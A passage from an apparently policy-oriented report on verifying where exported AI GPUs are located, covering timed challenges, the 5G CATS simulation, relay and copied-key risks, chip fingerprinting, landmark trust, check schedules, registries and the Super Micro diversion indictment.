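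IAPS says that published location methods assume, often implicitly, that an operator has no such line, and it found no calculations of how much time one would save. It estimated very roughly that leasing a single strand of fibre between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. At the same rates per mile, a line from Shenzhen to Johor would cost about $160,000 to $2.4 million a month, though undersea capacity may be priced quite differently. That could be worth paying to hide $300 million of servers, but not a handful of GPUs.

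Avellar and Grunewald recommend countering fast private connections with a registry of each chip's declared site and with dense landmarks near places with a high risk of diversion. Both would help because the verifier could then choose a landmark close to the declared site, and a private line could save little time over such a short distance.

The safest defence is to set T from geographic distance. Light in a vacuum would take 13.1 ms to travel from Singapore to Hainan and back, so if a verifier in Singapore rejects every reply that takes longer, no relay from China can pass, however direct its route. A threshold based on honest timings can be stricter and detect shorter moves, but it should never exceed the distance-based limit unless the verifier can safely subtract some of the response time.

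### Why steady replies matter more than short ones

Delay adds slack only if it varies, because a constant delay raises T and Tmin equally. A GPU that takes anywhere from 1 to 21 ms to sign adds 20 ms of slack, just enough to hide a relay from Hainan to Johor. A GPU that always takes 50 ms adds none, even though it is slower.

Judging a slow GPU by its slack has the same weakness as subtracting its response time. An operator that found a way to sign faster could use the saved time for signal travel, and the slack wouldn't reflect it. A short response time still helps because it limits how much time can be saved.

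### The 5G CATS simulation

The most detailed test of relays against AI chips is the simulation that Rajaraman and colleagues published in November 2026. Their system, 5G CATS, would put a 5G radio, a cryptographic engine and a locking circuit inside the GPU's package. The verifier would send challenges through a private 5G cell that a licensed carrier would run at the data center. Because the radio link ends inside the package, the host computer and its software can't affect the timing.

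A device on a mobile network has to wait its turn to transmit. On ordinary 5G, as configured in the simulation, a turn comes every 10 ms. 5G CATS uses a low-latency service, meant for applications such as remote surgery and factory control, on which a turn comes every 1.25 ms. The simulation compared the two services in 20 versions of a cell, with 1,000 challenges in each. Every cell had one GPU, 300 metres from the base station with a clear line of sight, and no other traffic. For each service, the simulation set T to the time within which 99.9% of honest replies arrived.

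| | Ordinary 5G | 5G CATS |
|---|---|---|
| Median round trip | 40.25 ms | 3.92 ms |
| Fastest honest reply, Tmin | 17.11 ms | 3.11 ms |
| Acceptance threshold, T | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Slack | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Estimated hideable distance | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Relay length from which every reply failed | 2,000 km | 300 km |

The 3,928 km figure for ordinary 5G is pessimistic because it depends on the two fastest of 20,000 replies. Few relayed replies had such favorable conditions, so the verifier already rejected all of them at 2,000 km. The slack was 29.15 ms on ordinary 5G and 2.51 ms on 5G CATS when measured from the fastest 1% of replies instead.

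Ordinary 5G also hid some of the relay's delay. A 750 km relay should add 7.5 ms, but it added less than 1 ms to the median round trip because the reply usually still arrived in time for the same turn to transmit. The verifier rejected 0.4% of replies over a 1,000 km relay and 51% over 1,500 km. With 5G CATS, nearly all of the relay's delay showed up in the measurement, and the verifier rejected 1% of replies over a 50 km relay, 27% over 150 km and 99% over 250 km.

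The simulation supports the argument that a steady delay matters more than a short one. Putting 1,000 km of fibre between the verifier and the 5G network raised T from 5.72 to 15.95 ms but left the slack almost unchanged, at 2.62 ms. Using ten routers on the path instead of three increased the slack only to 2.67 ms. Lengthening the cell's time slots mattered much more, because it made the waiting time vary more. Slots four times as long raised the hideable distance from 260 to 973 km.

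Rajaraman and colleagues compare their system, 5G CATS, with PowerCATS, an earlier proposal that sends the timed messages over power lines and also locks a chip that fails. They assumed an attacker 3,000 km away whose signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, with no routers or queues. The verifier could be up to 1,410 km from an honest GPU with 5G CATS, or 291 to 619 km with PowerCATS, before this attacker could answer as quickly as the GPU. Ordinary 5G failed at any distance because its 56.40 ms threshold was already far above the attacker's 20 ms round trip. The comparison with PowerCATS is loose because its published figures come from a formula that leaves out queues, while those for 5G CATS come from simulated traffic.

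These results don't show what deployed GPUs can do, because Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have no radio in the package and each approved site would need its own 5G cell. The simulation never had two GPUs competing for the same cell, while a real cell might serve thousands. It also left out two features of the low-latency service that should make replies faster, and assumed ideal radio conditions, which should make the results look better than they would in practice. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore don't claim that their figures are a lower or upper bound on a real cell's performance.

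### The cost of rejecting honest replies

A verifier can reduce the slack by lowering T, but then more honest replies will be too slow. If T is set at the 99.9th percentile of honest reply times, about one honest reply in a thousand fails. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers roughly 100,000 GPUs. A verifier that challenged each of that many GPUs once a day would wrongly reject about 100 replies a day.

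Punishing a GPU for a single failure would be a mistake, because an honest GPU that passes each round with probability 0.999 has only a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of passing 1,000 in a row. As soon as a chip fails a round, PowerCATS erases a key that the chip needs to start up. When Rajaraman and colleagues applied such a rule to their simulated replies, it disabled 11 of the 20 honest GPUs on the low-latency service and 9 of the 20 on ordinary 5G.

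5G CATS instead gives the GPU a short lease each time it passes a check, and the GPU can compute until the lease expires. If it fails, it gets no new lease, but it can resume work as soon as it passes again. No honest GPU in the replay had to stop for more than one round.

The verifier also counts failures and flags any GPU that fails 9 or more of its last 1,000 rounds. An honest GPU should fail about once in that many rounds. If failures are independent, the chance of exactly k failures is close to

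e⁻¹/k!

Adding this up for nine or more gives about one in a million. A relayed GPU fails more often and soon reaches the limit:

| Relay length | GPUs flagged within 1,000 rounds | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest GPU) | 0 of 20 | |
| 50 km | 14 of 20 | |
| 100 km | 20 of 20 | Median of 374 rounds |
| 300 km | 20 of 20 | Within 9 rounds |

The 100 km relay is well within the 260 km that can be hidden, so most of its replies pass. The verifier still detects it because the extra millisecond makes failures several times more common than they should be. With a 50 km relay, 0.95% of replies fail, only just above the 0.9% threshold for raising a flag, so some relayed GPUs go undetected.

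The one-in-a-million figure cannot be assumed to hold over the internet without further testing. It depends on failures being independent. They showed no sign of clustering in the simulated cells, but those cells had no other traffic. On a real network, a busy hour could easily slow nine honest replies in a row. Rajaraman and colleagues say that 20 simulated GPUs are too few to establish an operational false-alarm rate. A flag is therefore a good reason to repeat the test on another day or send an inspector, but not to disable the GPU.

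For an occasional location check, the verifier can be stricter without rejecting more honest GPUs, since one fast reply is enough to show that a GPU is nearby. Suppose it sets T at the median honest time and requires at least one of 20 replies to arrive within T. If the replies are independent, an honest GPU fails with probability (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million. In the 5G CATS simulation, the median was only 0.81 ms above the fastest reply, so the estimated hideable distance would shrink from 260 km to 81 km.

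Whichever rule the verifier uses, it needs honest timings to set T, and Rajaraman and colleagues say that collecting them without interference from the chip's owner is an open problem. An operator that slowed its replies during calibration would get a higher T and therefore more slack. The verifier could avoid this by calibrating with its own test GPU at the site while an inspector is present, and by never raising T above the limit from the map.

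## When the key, the landmark or the silence misleads

A time limit based on map distance stops a relay from China because the challenge has to travel to the distant GPU and back. But with a copy of the GPU's attestation key, an ordinary computer in Johor can sign the challenge and answer the landmark in Singapore within a few milliseconds while the GPU is in Shenzhen. Changing the assumed signal speed would not reveal the substitution. Even perfect timing can't establish the GPU's location if the landmark is faulty or compromised, or if the GPU never replies.

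### Copied keys

Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks that recover secret keys from hardware. Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing features to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. They don't report that anyone has extracted a GPU's key.

Each GPU has its own key, so a smuggler with 10,000 GPUs would have to repeat the attack 10,000 times and risk ruining expensive chips, unless one attack exposed a secret that many of the GPUs share.

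A copied key is hard to detect from outside. A reply after 1 ms would be suspicious if the real GPU needs at least 50 ms to sign, and so would two replies signed with the same key from places too far apart for one chip to have produced both. But a careful operator would avoid both mistakes, so their absence doesn't show that the key is safe.

For future chips, Petrie and colleagues propose a sealed enclosure that erases the signing key when it detects tampering. The enclosure could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. The tamper detector would be separate from the processor that communicates with the outside, so nobody could trigger it remotely. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have no such enclosure, so the verifier must either trust the key or find another way to recognise the chip.

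### Recognising a GPU by its physical variation

Manufacturing makes every chip slightly different, and a program can measure some of the differences. Tee and Happel make the GPU's processing units race to read a shared counter and add one to it. The order in which they reach the counter depends partly on these differences, so the numbers they read form a fingerprint of the chip.

The verifier sends a random number, called a seed, that changes the details of the race. Each seed gives a different fingerprint, so the operator can't record one answer and reuse it. Before a GPU goes on sale, somebody runs the program with many seeds and stores the fingerprints. Later the verifier sends one of those seeds and compares the new fingerprint with the stored one.

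Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented H200s, with two seeds and ten runs per seed, for a total of 480 runs. They stored eight runs from each set of ten as fingerprints and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. A single run matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs identified the right GPU every time, with a 95% confidence interval whose lower bound is 98.5%.

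That is a good result for GPUs of the same model, which are the hardest to tell apart. But a verifier has to decide whether one GPU is the chip it is supposed to be, not pick the closest match from 24, so it needs a cut-off for how much a fingerprint may change. Tightening the cut-off makes the verifier accept fewer substitutes but reject more genuine GPUs, and the published accuracy doesn't give either error rate. Fingerprints from the same GPU occasionally varied a lot. Tee and Happel also say that someone still has to test whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes.

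Alpay and Alpay have better evidence on stability, but for a different fingerprint, based on how quickly each processing unit reads from memory. They ran an RTX 5090, a consumer Blackwell GPU, at full load for six hours and took a fingerprint every minute. The typical variation was 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average time to read from memory.

Alpay and Alpay's perfect score in telling two Blackwell GPUs apart is weaker evidence, because all 358 processing units they classified came from those two chips, which were different models. They rely on earlier research for distinguishing two GPUs of the same model. Their method is more convincing as a check on the type of GPU. The V100's memory behaved as a single block, while the H200 and B200 each showed two halves, and reading across the divide added a delay of about 30 cycles. An operator would therefore struggle to pass off a V100 as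 a B200.

Registration could be a burden. If a verifier checked each GPU daily for five years, with a new seed each time and eight stored runs per seed, registering one GPU would take about 12 hours at 2.9 seconds per run. Using 20 new seeds a day, so that the verifier could keep the fastest reply, would raise that to ten days. The stored fingerprints would also have to stay secret, because anyone who stole them would have the right answers.

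GPUs already in data centers were sold without this step. An inspector would have to register them on site, because the operator could connect any GPU it liked during a remote registration.

### Fitting a fingerprint into a timed reply

Unless a minimum run time is subtracted, a 2.9-second run would add 290,000 km to the distance bound at fibre speed. Subtracting it carries the same risk as subtracting a signing time. If the operator made the program 1% faster, it would save 29 ms, enough to hide a GPU 2,900 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,590 km from Johor. Tee and Happel recognise this problem and the risk that an operator could hide extra distance in ordinary variation, but they don't say how much their run times vary.

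Alpay and Alpay admit that network timing alone is open to relays. Hashing the timing together with a separately measured fingerprint doesn't prevent relays either, because the timing and the fingerprint can come from different machines.

Splitting the fingerprint into short pieces and timing each one might solve this. A thousand pieces of 2.9 ms would each add 290 km to the bound, and running 1% faster would gain only about 3 km. A GPU in China would return every piece too late for a landmark in Singapore. A nearby computer with a copied key could answer in time but wouldn't have the right values. Neither paper tests this, and such short runs might be too noisy to identify a chip, even if many were combined.

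Any version also fails if the operator can simulate the GPU quickly enough to answer without it. Tee and Happel suggest developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that an operator who had defeated the known ones couldn't be sure of passing the next test. That would deter some operators, but each reserve program would need its own registration runs on every GPU.

### When a landmark is wrong

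Avellar and Grunewald warn that a compromised landmark can make a distant GPU look close without any interference on the network. If a GPU in Shenzhen answers a landmark in Singapore after 30 ms, whoever controls the landmark can record 3 ms. The signature doesn't reveal the change, because it proves that the GPU answered the challenge but not when. Leaking the challenge before starting the clock would have the same effect. A falsely long time does less harm, since it only makes an honest GPU fail.

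A landmark in the wrong place can be just as misleading. If the verifier's records put a landmark in Singapore but someone has moved it to Hong Kong, a 3 ms reply appears to show that a GPU is within 300 km of Singapore. The GPU is actually within 300 km of Hong Kong and could be in Shenzhen.

A clock that runs slightly fast or slow hardly affects a round-trip measurement, but one that jumps during the measurement can ruin it. Servers routinely correct their clocks over the internet, and a backward step of 5 ms would make the radius 750 km too small, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. A landmark can avoid this by timing replies with a counter that these corrections don't affect.

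Landmarks can check one another's positions with the same signed challenges they send to GPUs. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from the Singapore landmark in 6 ms, the Singapore landmark is within 600 km, assuming the signals travel at fibre speed. A reply from Hong Kong would have taken at least 25 ms. This check finds a landmark that someone has moved, but not one that is in the right place and records false times for GPUs.

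Comparing the discs from several landmarks doesn't reliably catch false times either. If the GPU is in Shenzhen, an honest landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets its reply after at least 25 ms, which gives a disc with a radius of at least 2,500 km. That disc also contains Johor, so it doesn't conflict with the false 3 ms reading from Singapore. The verifier would just conclude that the connection to Kuala Lumpur was slow.

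A safer rule is to require readings from more than one landmark to rule out China independently. If up to f landmarks might be compromised, f + 1 must do so. *BFT-PoLoc* tolerates dishonest landmarks by discarding the fastest readings, which this rule avoids. However, an honest GPU has less time to answer if the second landmark is farther away. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Johor and 1,870 km from Hainan. At vacuum speed the limit there is 12.5 ms, and the network would take 6.3 ms of that at the median path inflation. This would leave the GPU about 6 ms to answer, compared with 12.8 ms for a landmark in Singapore over straight fibre.

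A second landmark in Singapore would largely avoid that problem. It should be in a different building and have a different owner, and preferably run different software, so that one break-in doesn't compromise both.

Alpay and Alpay handled their one impossible reading by looking for the position that agreed with the most probes. With 168 other readings, one error hardly matters. But a verifier near Johor might have only three useful landmarks, and a majority vote would mean little if the same company ran two of them. The verifier could at least publish the raw timings, as Alpay and Alpay did, so that others can repeat the calculation, though this wouldn't reveal a time that was already false when the landmark recorded it.

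### What a missing reply can support

Timed challenges work only once a GPU is installed and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the method can't detect diversion during shipping or storage. This is a serious gap, because smugglers often send GPUs on to China before they are installed.

A GPU can also be silent when its owner has reported its location honestly, for instance because it is broken, switched off or behind a firewall. The B200 that Alpay and Alpay rented didn't answer ordinary pings, so they timed a connection to an open port instead. Silence therefore needs an explanation, but it doesn't show where the GPU is.

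The strength of that evidence depends on how often honest GPUs fail to answer. Suppose 1% of registered GPUs are in China and never reply, while 5% of the honest ones are silent on any given day. Then about 17% of the silent GPUs are in China. If only 0.5% of honest GPUs stay silent for a whole month, about 67% of the GPUs silent for that long are in China. These rates are invented, but they show why a verifier should wait a while before treating silence as suspicious. It should also look for groups of GPUs that go silent together. A thousand GPUs from one shipment are unlikely to break down separately in the same week, though a power failure could silence them all.

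The verifier can't force a reply, since the operator can cut the power or refuse to run the test. Petrie and colleagues propose that future chips restrict their own operation when they can't confirm that they're in a permitted location, which would give the operator a reason to keep them connected. For existing GPUs, the pressure has to come from a regulator or supplier. For example, Nvidia could refuse to sell more GPUs to a customer with too many unexplained failures to reply.

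### How often to check

Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) periodically ask exporters or users to run a test with the nearest landmark, but they don't suggest an interval. If the operator knows the test is on the first of each month, it can take a GPU away on the second and bring it back just before the next test.

Unpredictable checks remove that certainty. If they come at random with an average interval of T days, the chance that an absence of h days falls entirely between checks is

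e^(−h/T)

| Length of absence | Checks once a day on average | Once a week | Once a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 14% | 75% | 94% |
| 7 days | 0.1% | 37% | 79% |
| 30 days | Almost zero | 1.4% | 37% |

Even daily checks would miss some two-day absences, but few operators would have a reason to ship servers to China and back for so short a time. A permanent move is much more likely, and any regular schedule will produce a missed reply soon afterwards. Weekly checks are probably enough to catch a permanent move, and Fleet Intelligence already attests Blackwell GPUs daily by default. The verifier's response to a missed reply matters more than whether checks are daily or weekly, because daily checks gain very little if operators can take three months to explain a missed reply.

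### A registry of expected locations

A missing reply is informative only if the verifier knows that one was due. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central BIS registry of chip serial numbers and owners. For timed challenges, the registry should also contain each GPU's public key, its declared building, the date by which it should be online, and any planned downtime.

BIS doesn't currently know how many chips are in a company's building. Its licence applications and export filings show only the total the company has received. Companies with Data Center Validated End User status must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but the general record-keeping rules don't require such logs. Including chips that change hands abroad would take cooperation from resellers and foreign governments, which may not be possible everywhere.

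A deadline for bringing GPUs online would partly cover the gap before installation. The operator could still claim that they were in storage, but only until the deadline passed. The verifier could then ask to see them.

Avellar and Grunewald propose calling randomly chosen GPUs in to a US embassy or consulate, a check that also works for a GPU in a box. They suggest requiring an established courier so that the operator can't easily send the chip from somewhere else. They would start in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Staff would have to check for replicas and swapped serial numbers.

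A registry can't reveal a GPU that nobody entered in it. Avellar and Grunewald draw a similar lesson from nuclear inspections, where the International Atomic Energy Agency's focus on individual facilities contributed to its failure to find Iraq's secret weapons program. The agency later started using a much wider range of information about each country. For GPUs, that would include sales records, customs data and tips.

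### The replica servers in the Super Micro indictment

Sending an inspector may not settle doubts about a silent GPU, because inspectors can also be fooled. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

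According to the indictment, the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers were supposed to be stored. Some were on display for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025 and again for a later Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas.

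The alleged deception also involved people and paperwork. According to the indictment, quoted in Scannell (2026), *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, one auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by the Southeast Asian company while Sun supplied photos and videos of the replicas. Prosecutors say the defendants arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that the company had enough data center space, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

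Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges. The case against Liaw and the third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, remains unproven, and Sun's plea doesn't by itself confirm every detail in the indictment.

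If the account is accurate, timed challenges alone would have received no response, which the company could have explained by saying that the servers were in storage. A 60-day deadline for coming online would have passed for the $510 million of servers by about mid-July 2025, a few weeks before the manufacturer's audit. The deadline wouldn't have brought the servers back, but it could have given the manufacturer a reason to stop later shipments.

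The inspections could also have included a simple test that a replica can't pass. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that equipment works, and suggest using serial numbers for a first screening and a signed attestation from a powered-on chip as confirmation. An inspector could choose a server at random, have it plugged in, and send its GPUs a challenge through a direct cable with every other connection removed. That would prevent a relay without measuring the delay. If the keys might have been copied, the inspector could also run a fingerprinting program, and its three-second run time wouldn't matter.

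If every server in a warehouse is a replica, testing one is enough, but if only 5% are, the inspector has to test 59 chosen at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one replica. That is a lot of work for one warehouse, so Avellar and Grunewald would use timed challenges for continuous monitoring, video inspections for periodic checks, and visits for high-risk exports or unexplained results.
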